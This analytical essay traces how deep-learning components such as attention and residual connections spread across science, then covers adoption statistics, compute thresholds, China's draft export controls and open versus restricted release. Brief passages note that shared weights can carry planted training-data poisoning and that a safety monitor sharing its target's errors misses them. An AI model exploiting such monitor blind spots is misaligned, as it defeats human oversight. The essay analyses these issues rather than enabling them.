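Selection makes transfer look easier than it is, but it doesn't explain why the surviving components work. SwiGLU and RMSNorm did well in Narang and colleagues' tests and are now standard in language models, which would be unlikely if components survived mostly by luck. Both studies tested changes to an already successful architecture, and only on language, so they provide little evidence about how often a completely new component would spread from one field to another.

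### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The evidence suggests that residual connections and attention spread for different reasons. Residual connections spread mainly because they make deep networks trainable, whatever the layers compute. Attention probably spread for several reasons: it can learn many kinds of structure when data are plentiful, its advantage over recurrent networks grew with larger budgets, and it ran efficiently and was easy to copy. These conditions usually occur together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A large language-model developer, for example, has plenty of data, large budgets and well-optimised code.

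A single large experiment could separate them. A team would choose several kinds of data, such as DNA, weather, molecules and daily sales, and train networks based on attention, convolution, recurrence and graph messages, each with and without residual connections. Every design would get the same amount of tuning at each of several compute budgets. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
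|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | Pretraining on another field's data, against random weights with the same average and spread | Pretraining helps even when the fields have nothing obvious in common |
| Training and scale | How fast the loss falls as the number of operations grows | Networks with the component improve faster in most fields |
| Hardware and software | Rankings by number of operations, then by running time on several chips | Attention leads on running time with current chips but not on operations |
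| Selection | Famous components, against a random sample of published ones, in fields new to both | The famous ones succeed no more often than the others |

The team would have to choose the random sample before seeing any results and include components that almost nobody uses. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the bias it was meant to measure.

Molecular simulation would be a good place to start, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh have already measured scaling rates for four graph networks. The comparison still needs a plain transformer that trains stably at larger sizes. Tuning it as carefully as the graph networks and testing it at the same budgets would show whether attention without built-in symmetry can match eSEN's rate of improvement.

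## How long a method takes to become routine in another field

Researchers applied the Transformer to photographs within a year and a half of its introduction and to global weather forecasting within five and a half years. The time from first use to routine use varied even more. In the table below, "by" marks the earliest known example, so the true date may be earlier.

| Field | Component and publication date | First use in the field | Previous best matched | Routine use |
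|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Residual connection, December 2015 | By September 2016 | By June 2017 | Standard by 2026 |
| Photographs | Transformer, June 2017 | By 2018 | October 2020 | About 2023 |
| Time series | Transformer, June 2017 | By 2019 | 2022 | Unclear |
| Protein structures | Transformer, June 2017 | By 2020 | 2020 | By 2026 |
| Robot control | Transformer, June 2017 | By 2021 | December 2022 | First paid jobs in 2026 |
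| Genomes | Transformer, June 2017 | By 2021 | By 2026 | Research only |
| Weather | Transformer, June 2017 | By November 2022 | November 2022 | February 2025 |
| Medical scans | Attention Residuals, March 2026 | Later in 2026 | No clear gain | None |

The six fields that took up the Transformer did so after a median of at most four years. Residual connections reached language processing within nine months, in a Google translation system that still used recurrent layers. The date of first use is a poor guide to when a method starts to perform well. Pangu-Weather matched the physics-based forecast as soon as it appeared, but time-series researchers published transformers for about three years before one of the models beat a linear layer.

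The last column is the least reliable, because laboratories rarely record the day they start to depend on a method. ECMWF is an exception because an operational forecast has an official start date, and the wait there was 27 months. These fields also may not be typical, because the transformer attracted a lot of attention in them. Counts that cover all of science avoid that problem.

### Papers that use trained models

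In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and 522,248 papers that cite them. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the sentences around it, by whether the citing researchers had used the foundation model, changed its weights or only mentioned it. Over five years, counting every citation as a use would have overstated adoption by 160 percent.

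Between 2016 and 2024, the share of publications that used a foundation model, with or without changes, rose 25-fold, from 0.06 to 1.5 percent. That is still low compared with microscopy, which an estimated 36 percent of biomedical studies use. Foundation model use had reached 38 percent in linguistics and 19 percent in computer science, but only 4.3 percent in engineering, which ranked third.

In linguistics and chemistry, the models had been out for 3.3 years on average when the paper appeared, and in physics for 6.0 years. These ages don't measure how long adoption took alone, because they also depend on how long people keep using a model. If a laboratory adopts a model in the year of its release and uses it for one paper a year for ten years, the model's age in those papers runs from 0 to 9 years and averages 4.5, even though the laboratory adopted it without delay.

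Scientists also prefer small models. In 2024 about two-fifths of the models they used had fewer than 100 million parameters, while nearly three-quarters of newly built models had at least a billion. Cost probably explains part of this, but a laboratory that counts cells in microscope images may not need anything larger. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models appear in higher-impact journals and attract more citations. Even if model size made no difference, this could happen because well-funded laboratories can afford larger models and also publish more prominent papers.

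Since 2019, 78 percent of the models researchers adopted have had open weights. Researchers changed the weights in 40 percent of their uses of open models, compared with 18 percent for closed ones, so open weights seem to help them fit a model to their own field's data.

Researchers also adopt components without pretrained weights. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, identified 4,656 natural-science papers that used deep learning, of which 1,833, or 39 percent, reused a pretrained model. The other teams presumably trained their own networks. Of the papers that reused a model, 1,329 adapted it to a new task. That number may be too high, because the team checked its automatic classifier against only 20 hand-labelled answers. Trišović and colleagues found that uncorrected classifiers of this kind overstate modification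 by 124 percent.

### Does use now peak sooner?

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through about 108,500 papers that cite them. For each release year, the study fits a curve to yearly use u, as a share of each model's own maximum, against the model's age τ:

u = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

age at peak = −β₁ / (2β₂)

For models released in 2023, β₁ is 1.38 and β₂ is −0.45, so use peaked when the models were 1.38 / 0.90 ≈ 1.5 years old. Use of models released in 2019 peaked when they were 4.0 years old. The last column of the table divides the age at peak by the length of the record.

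| Release year | Years of data | Age at peak use | Peak as share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 years | 57% |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 57% |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 years | 58% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 years | 50% |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 years | 50% |

In every cohort, the peak falls near the middle of the record. This is suspicious because the data end in 2025, too early to show a four-year rise for a model released in 2023.

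Trišović left out models whose use had not yet peaked. Excluding many recent models would exaggerate the shortening, but only three were excluded, one each from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so the exclusion itself does little harm. But the rule can miss models that are still growing. If a model's use reaches 20, 90 and then 100 percent of its maximum in three successive years, the fitted curve bends over shortly before the last observation, and the rule counts the model as past its peak even though its use rose every year.

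Comparing cohorts at the same age avoids the problem of unequal records. Between ages 1.5 and 2.5, the fitted curve for the 2023 models changes by

1.38 × (2.5 − 1.5) − 0.45 × (2.5² − 1.5²) = −0.42

while the curve for the 2019 models rises by about 0.2. The newer models were already losing users at an age when the older ones were still gaining them, and the length of the record can't explain that. Incomplete data for 2025 could explain some of it, because the database adds papers with a delay. To produce the whole drop, however, it would have to be missing about two-fifths of that year's relevant papers.

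Trišović's own check supports the same conclusion. Across all the models, the time to peak falls by 27 percent with each later release year, but among models with at least four years of possible data it falls by 18 percent. At 18 percent a year, the time to peak would fall from 4.0 years to 1.8 over four years, rather than to 1.5. The shortening is probably real but somewhat overstated.

An earlier peak in a model's use is weaker evidence that science adopts methods faster, because use also peaks early if a better model replaces it after a year, even when laboratories take as long as ever to try something new. Trišović considers replacement a natural explanation but notes that the data are not enough to identify the cause.

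The two studies seem to conflict, since one finds scientists using models that are three to six years old and the other finds use peaking after 18 months. Most of the difference comes from the kind of model. Vision models account for 62 percent of the uses in the 2025 study, and they include old convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG. Language models account for 25 percent. If the vision models in use averaged six years old and everything else two (both numbers are invented), the overall average would be

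0.62 × 6 + 0.38 × 2 ≈ 4.5 years

This explanation fits linguistics, where language models dominate and the models used are among the youngest of any field. The 2025 study also averages over papers going back to 2016, while the 18-month figure covers only models released in 2023.

### Waves of techniques

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, counted techniques instead of trained models. They searched titles and abstracts for 255 terms and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. The number of publications grew steadily until about 2015 and then faster, led at first by convolutional and other deep networks. Since 2022, mentions of large language models, GPT and ChatGPT have grown fastest. It therefore took about five years after the Transformer appeared for its descendants to change the mix of methods across science.

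The trends are more useful than the totals, because the search terms are broad enough to include linear regression and "robot", and an abstract can mention a technique that the researchers didn't use. Logistic regression was the most common term over the whole period, appearing in 11 percent of the papers, compared with 4 percent for deep learning. The share of convolutional networks has fallen since 2021. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that transformers made them redundant for many tasks, but the share could also have fallen because the use of other methods grew faster.

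*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tried to separate works that use AI from those that only mention it, across 227 million works, and also found exponential growth after 2015. The study found that AI-supported research was confined to a few topics with close ties to computer science. A field's average use of AI can therefore rise while most of its specialists work as before. AI-supported papers were also retracted more often in most fields, so some of the growth consists of work that proved unreliable.

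Astronomers have used neural networks since the late 1980s, but deep learning almost never appeared in their papers until about 2016. In *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, Ting (2025) tracked individual techniques in astronomy preprints up to July 2025.

| Technique | Published | Growth in astronomy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet | 2014–2015 | From 2016 | 1–2 years |
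| U-Net | 2015 | From 2018 | 3 years |
| Variational autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers | 2013 | From 2018 | 5 years |
| Normalising flows, which model complicated probability distributions | 2015 | From 2020 | 5 years |
| Transformers | 2017 | After 2022 | At least 5 years |

The gap did not shrink. Convolution probably spread quickly because astronomers already had large collections of images to use it on. Attention suits irregular series of observations and spectra, where the lines of a single element lie far apart. By 2025 deep learning appeared in 5 percent of papers, about as many as older forms of machine learning. *Knowledge Graph in Astronomical Research with Large Language Models* (2024) placed most machine-learning concepts at the edge of the field and suggested that astronomers still relied mainly on classical techniques such as linear regression.

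### Delphi-2M: from GPT-2 to disease histories

Delphi-2M, a small transformer that estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history, needed little technical adaptation but is still far from routine use in medicine. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it from nanoGPT, a public implementation of GPT-2 (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). It has 2.2 million parameters, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2, and the team trained it on medical records without reusing weights from a model trained on text.

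Each token is a person's first diagnosis of a disease, together with their age at the time. Further tokens give sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The blocks, including their residual connections, stayed much as they were in GPT-2. The team changed what surrounds them:

- The model encodes a person's age in place of a token's position, because the gap between two diagnoses may be a week or 20 years.
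- Random "no event" tokens, one every five years on average, let the model update its estimates during healthy periods.
- The attention mask hides diagnoses recorded at the same time as well as later ones, since their order is unknown.
- A second output predicts how long it will be until the next event.

For the second output, the network assigns each possible event i a rate λ_i. Then

P(next event is j) = λ_j / Σ λ_i

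average wait = 1 / Σ λ_i

Suppose only two diseases are possible, with rates of 0.02 and 0.06 a year. The probability that the second occurs before the first is 0.06 / 0.08 = 75 percent, and the average wait until either occurs is 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 years. The formula for the probability is the softmax that GPT-2 already used, so predicting the wait mainly required adding a term to the loss. An ordinary GPT with "no event" tokens ranked diseases almost as well as Delphi-2M, but Delphi-2M also gives a usable estimate of when they will occur.

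Getting the data was harder than changing the code. The model learned from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and links their answers to medical records. Researchers must apply to use UK Biobank, and they need a separate application for the Danish records used for an outside test, which are available only in secure environments. The amount of data also limited the model's size, since about 2 million parameters worked best for a dataset this large.

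The table gives the average AUROC across diseases, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, UK participants not used in training | 0.76 |
| The same participants, ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| Later UK records, after a one-year gap | 0.69 |
| Records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, same weights | 0.67 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison between countries. A drop of 0.02 is small, especially as the Danish records contained nothing about smoking, drinking or weight. Delphi-2M did about as well as established risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood measurement, HbA1c. When it simulated people's health from the age of 60, about 17 percent of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent for predictions from age and sex alone.

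Some of the patterns the model learned reflect how records were kept. UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some people and periods, and the model predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with another hospital record as for those without one. Being in hospital may indicate a real risk, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of these associations are artefacts. The volunteers are also wealthier and more often white than the British population, and the data include nobody who died before recruitment.

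CORDIS's *What comes next for your health and when* says the disease-prediction model is not ready for clinical use. Moritz Gerstung, one of the model's developers, discusses why clinics don't use it yet in an interview with Helmholtz, *AI predicts disease risk*. Good predictions on old records don't show that patients live longer or better when doctors act on those predictions. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's associations as causes, and say that regulation of AI for clinical decisions is still at an early stage. They expect fewer rules for planning uses, such as estimating how many people in a region will need cancer care.

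### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect a path like Delphi-2M's. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats progress in methods, the development of applications and adoption as separate processes. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes longer because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to rearrange their work and regulators have to decide what to allow. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

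The share of publications that used a foundation model in 2024, 1.5 percent, fits this view, and so does astronomy's five-year wait for transformers. Weather forecasting fits it less well, because ECMWF moved quickly even though bad forecasts can lead to deaths. It could do so partly because it already had a system for checking every forecast against the weather that followed, and because the new model replaced one step in an existing process. The Diffusion Transformer also replaced one part of an existing system, and companies adopted it even faster.

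Adoption seems to depend less on how dangerous mistakes are than on how fast users can find them. Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. A warning about a disease ten years away takes ten years to check. Researchers can check sooner by using old records, but those can't show whether the warning would have helped.

### General-purpose models and coding agents

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that a general-purpose model can remove whole stages of the path to routine use. A sociologist who wanted to sort 10,000 interview answers used to need labelled examples and a fine-tuned network. Now a written description of the categories may be enough. Between 2020 and 2023, scientists' use of closed models, many of them very large language models, grew by 423 percent a year, compared with 24 percent for open models. Robotics may be changing in a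 similar way, since language models now lead Playground's robot-control index, ahead of dedicated robot models.

The use of closed models grew from almost nothing, though. By 2024, researchers across all of science had used models with more than 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times. In a survey that Trišović cites, 81 percent of researchers say they use language models, but that includes anyone who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph or fix a script. The 1.5 percent figure covers only papers in which a model helped to produce the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can cite the survey, and their supporters can cite the paper count.

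Coding agents could speed up another part of the path. An agent can read a paper from another field, adapt its code to new data and run the tests. The four changes that turned GPT-2 into Delphi-2M look like work that current agents could do quickly. How much time this saves overall depends on how much of the path is programming. If programming takes a share s of the total and an agent makes it k times as fast, the whole path speeds up by a factor of

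1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose an agent programs ten times as fast as a person. A five-year medical project where programming takes a tenth of the time would go about 1.1 times as fast overall and still take about four and a half years. A one-year project where programming takes half the time would go 1.8 times as fast and take under seven months. XAttnRes, which its developers could test on public scans, was probably closer to the one-year project.

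Ting makes a similar argument about astronomy and describes agents already at work there. One, called Mephisto, compares physical models with a galaxy's measured light and proposes changes to the model when they disagree. Others have searched for better algorithms to detect gravitational waves. But Ting considers verification the bottleneck, because a new theory of dark matter is easy to propose, while testing it takes simulations that need a lot of computing and a detailed understanding of observational biases. Agents have improved a good deal since Ting wrote this in summer 2025 and can now do more of the analysis themselves, but that doesn't supply missing observations or make a telescope available sooner.

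None of the 2026 studies measures how much time coding agents save when a method moves between fields, and their designs would miss most of that saving. Méndez Isla and colleagues developed their own analysis code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a search of titles and abstracts would not find this use. Trišović used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to choose and write robustness tests, which would not show up in a count of citations to papers that introduce models. Public code repositories would be a better source, since many record when someone adapted a method and some record whether an agent wrote the changes. Researchers could use these records to compare how long methods of similar difficulty take to go from publication to a first working version in another field, with and without an agent.

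## What shared components mean for forecasting, safety and policy

### Three budgets and one capability

A coding agent can shorten the programming, but someone still has to pay for training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how the falling cost of training changes who can build what. Hardware converts an investment i, in dollars, into a compute budget b, and algorithms convert that budget into performance p:

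b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the largest developers keep reaching new levels first (the performance effect).

The curves in the paper are only conceptual, but it also reports rates that allow a numerical example. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together they divide the cost of a given result each year by

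2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

The price of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That is a factor of about 200, close to the factor of roughly 160 given by the formula.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and three developers have budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. At this rate, the cost falls a hundredfold every 3.6 years.

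| Time | Cost of the capability | Who can train it | What $1 billion buys, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | The largest developer | $1 billion |
| After 3.6 years | $10 million | The largest and the middle one | $100 billion |
| After 7.2 years | $100,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

The capability has spread to everyone, but the largest developer can still buy a hundred times as much training as the median one. That lead matters less on tasks where performance can only improve so far. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress makes hardly any difference.

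However, a system can keep becoming more useful as its accuracy nears a ceiling, as Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) argue in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, from which Pilz and colleagues partly derived their model. A system that succeeds with probability p completes p / (1 − p) tasks on average before its first failure. Suppose the middle developer's system fails 2 percent of the time and the largest developer's 0.5 percent, and a few years of progress divide both rates by four. The difference in accuracy shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to less than 0.4. But the middle developer's system goes from 49 tasks before failing to 199, and the largest developer's from 199 to 799. The better system still completes about four times as many, which is a large advantage for a robot that handles plates.

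The example keeps budgets constant, whereas the largest developers have increased theirs. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also note that leading developers publish less than they used to, so smaller ones may receive improvements late. Open weights shorten the wait, because developers can download a model before they can afford to train one. The forecasting model predicts only when someone could train a system, and the measured adoption lags show that routine use can come years later.

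### Fields with little data

Cheaper compute helps only if there are enough data to train on. Tucker and colleagues made a similar argument about data efficiency, the performance a system gets from a given amount of data. If f(d) is the performance with d examples, an improvement in data efficiency changes it to f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d. The improvement again has an access effect, because reaching a given performance takes fewer examples, and a performance effect, because the same number of examples gives better performance.

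The form of g determines which fields gain most. Pretraining on related data acts roughly like adding a fixed number of examples, so g(d) = d + c. More informative measurements act more like multiplying the number of examples, so g(d) = a·d. The table compares a field with 100 examples to one with a million.

| Improvement | Field with 100 examples | Field with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the equivalent of 10,000 examples | 101 times as many | 1 percent more |
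| Multiplying the value of each example by 10 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

Pretraining could therefore matter most where data are scarce, but the results for robots and time series suggest that c depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the new task.

The two models together predict that cheaper chips alone will change little in a field with little data. AlphaFold 2 took only days to train, but laboratories had needed months or years for each experimental structure. Capabilities in such a field spread when someone shares a dataset or a relevant pretrained model. A company that keeps its data private, as Figure could do with its recordings of household chores, can keep its lead even as compute gets cheaper.

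Better data efficiency can also concentrate an industry. A self-driving car has little commercial value until it is safe enough to sell, so if an improvement lifts only the company with the most data over that threshold, that company has the whole market for a time. Tucker and colleagues also warn about safety, because a small training set contains few rare cases, and so does a test set drawn from the same source. A hospital's model could therefore score well on the test but fail on unusual patients, unless someone deliberately added such patients to it.

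Both models leave open whether an improvement helps all budgets equally. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and gains that grow with compute change the forecast. Suppose a new component multiplies the effective budget of a developer with $100,000 by 2, one with $10 million by 10 and one with $1 billion by 50. The largest developer's lead over the middle one grows from 100 times to 500. The middle developer now has the equivalent of $100 million, which is still too little for a capability that used to cost $1 billion. A forecaster who applied the largest developer's gain to everyone would expect the capability to spread much sooner than it would. Most laboratories outside the AI industry have budgets closer to the smallest of the three.

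### Shared designs and shared weights

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford warned of "homogenisation". When many developers build on a few foundation models, an improvement in one model benefits every system derived from it, but those systems can also inherit its defects. Bommasani and colleagues also applied the term to the spread of transformers across fields, although sharing a design carries a different risk from sharing trained weights.

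Trained weights can pass on a model's mistakes and the effects of anything an attacker planted in its training data. A hospital that adopts only the design inherits its limitations, such as the heavy computation needed for long inputs, but not the original model's errors about a drug.

The best evidence on shared failures comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. The paper also estimated how this agreement varies with the two models' characteristics. The last two rows of the table are derived from the estimated coefficients for accuracy.

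| Characteristic of the pair | Change in agreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Same base architecture | +7.6 percentage points |
| Same company | +6.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 |
| Both two standard deviations more accurate than average | +14.6 |

The first row doesn't isolate the effect of shared designs, although it looks like evidence against them. Nearly all the models on this leaderboard are transformers, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same few open-weight models, so two models listed under one architecture often share weights as well.

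A second leaderboard, with 71 models, suggests how strong the effect of shared weights can be. When two models there both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. For two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on the other's language model, the figure was 97 percent. That is only one pair, and the figure was even higher for a pair from Google and the company Writer with no publicly known connection. A clean test would require training the same design on different data and different designs on the same data, then comparing the errors. Kim and colleagues could not do this because they worked with existing models.

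Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. They may have been trained on largely the same web pages. Wrong answer keys could also be responsible, because every model that answers correctly is then counted as making the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its test got wrong. On one, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Someone would have to check the keys before treating these errors as shared misconceptions.

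The weather models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast have different designs but learned from the same data, and both underestimated record-breaking heat. The training data or the loss function probably explains this shared error, since the models don't share an architecture.

Correlated errors matter most when people treat several models' answers as independent opinions. Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A safety monitor that tends to make the same mistakes as the system it watches would likewise fail to catch them.

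They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview, though some of them may have been poor candidates for the job. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, applicants more often got jobs they preferred when all employers used the same model, so using the same model isn't harmful by every measure.

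### Sparse autoencoders in protein models

Shared methods also make it easier to reuse tools for inspecting models. A single entry in a network's internal vectors often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers who study language models therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector h as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

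z = TopK(W₁h)

ĥ = W₂z

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices until ĥ is close to h. Researchers then look for what the inputs that activate each feature have in common.

*InterPLM* (2024) applied the method to ESM-2, the protein model that SimpleFold uses to encode sequences. Single entries of ESM-2's vectors mixed several concepts, while the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that InterPLM found thousands of these features, corresponding to binding sites, recurring structural patterns and functional regions of proteins. The 2026 paper also describes an autoencoder for ESMC, a later protein model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder expands vectors of 2,560 entries into 16,384 possible features, with 64 active for each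 amino acid. Goodfire and the Arc Institute have also trained a sparse autoencoder on the genome model Evo 2.

These features are harder to check than those of a language model. Anyone can read ten sentences and judge whether they are all about rivers, but *InterPLM* notes that judging a biological feature takes expertise, and that interpretability remains subjective in any field. Databases of known protein functions help with familiar features, but a feature that matches nothing in them could be a discovery or an artefact, and further work is needed to find out which. GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions of all 16,384 features in the ESMC study, so each description is best treated as a hypothesis.

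A sparse autoencoder needs only the vectors from some layer, so researchers could also train one on GraphCast. The method's success in biology is therefore not evidence of any special benefit from attention. The method might help show whether a model has learned something its developers tried to exclude, such as the features of a dangerous virus. But failing to find such a feature would not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

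### Where control is still possible

Nobody can withdraw a published component such as attention, because anyone who knows the formula can write the code again. Withholding the formula might only have delayed its spread, since separate groups often arrive at similar designs, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did when they redesigned the residual connection. Governments and developers who want to limit a capability therefore have to control something else the capability requires.

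| Point of control | Why control is possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large training runs need expensive clusters with few owners | Requirements fall every year, and specialised models need little |
| Sensitive data | The holder can refuse access | Others may already have copies or a substitute |
| Trained weights | They are costly to recreate and easy to keep on a private server | One release or theft is permanent |
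| Deployment | A company that hosts a model can monitor users and close accounts | It has no power over copies elsewhere |
| Physical inputs | Suppliers of DNA, for example, can check orders and customers | Many harms, such as cyberattacks, need no special materials |

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold.

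A threshold of this kind is easy to apply and covers the developers who are likely to encounter new general capabilities first, but its coverage declines as algorithms improve. At the rate measured for image recognition, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, and a developer could then produce it without reaching the threshold.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations also misses most scientific models. Pilz and colleagues give 10²⁰ for the first AlphaFold, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each a token, took about 2 × 10²⁴, or a fifth of the threshold. The threshold also covers only general-purpose models, and neither of these is one. An American executive order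 of 2023 set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Attention, residual connections and the newer designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot are all in that category.

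China's draft export controls concentrate instead on weights, data and deployment. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports restrictions on exporting models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but could still offer access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua. This distinction is sensible because remote access leaves the weights with the company. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data.

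The number of parameters is a rougher measure than compute. Moonshot's test model, for example, had 48 billion parameters but used only 3 billion for any one token, so it took about a sixteenth of the compute its full size would suggest. A developer could also stay under 2 trillion parameters and train for longer.

The proposal favours open release. It exempts models that developers have already released, which should include the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and would give later open-source releases automatic licences. Xinhua says these licences would allow export almost as soon as a company files the paperwork. A company could therefore find it easier to publish a model's weights for everyone than to install a private copy for one foreign customer. This makes sense for supporting open-source development, but it does little to prevent misuse. For the most dangerous tools, including AI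 that generates and modifies malicious software, the ministries propose an outright export ban.

The commerce ministry also says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That rule suits a policy meant to protect a technological lead better than one meant to protect safety. An old model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous after better ones appear, and by then more people can afford to run it.

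The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, the October notice requires exporters of the listed technologies to register each transfer, naming the recipient, the country and the intended use. 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported within a week that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered transfers. Even if the government approves every transfer, it will have a record of where the technology went.

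### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Besides the benefits already seen with Evo 2, openness helps outsiders inspect models. For example, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 because Meta had released its weights. Pilz and colleagues add that individuals and small research groups have a wider range of interests than companies, so they are likely to find uses that companies would not pursue. Openness also limits the power of the few developers who can afford the largest training runs.

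The main argument for restriction is that it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. The largest developers usually discover such a capability first, and in the earlier example the middle developer could not train a model with it for another 3.6 years. During that period, governments and companies can prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the more capable model. Publishing the weights ends that period immediately. Pilz and colleagues cite a proposal for structured access, in which outside researchers examine a model without receiving its weights. This keeps some of the benefits of independent scrutiny, but a laboratory can't build on such a model as freely as on one it has downloaded.

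These arguments apply differently to components and weights. Restricting publication of a component would slow every field that uses it, including weather forecasting and medical imaging, and a determined group could probably reinvent it. Weights with a specific dangerous ability are a better target for restriction, because fewer people have a legitimate need for them and recreating them takes money and data. Data can be a weak barrier, though. Tucker and colleagues cite a 2019 system that could produce a convincing fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames.

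How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, so even a few months' delay could prevent many attacks. Defence may be much harder in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. If developing and testing a treatment takes ten years, a delay of 3.6 years would end before the treatment was ready, and controls on DNA synthesis would still be needed long after the weights had spread.
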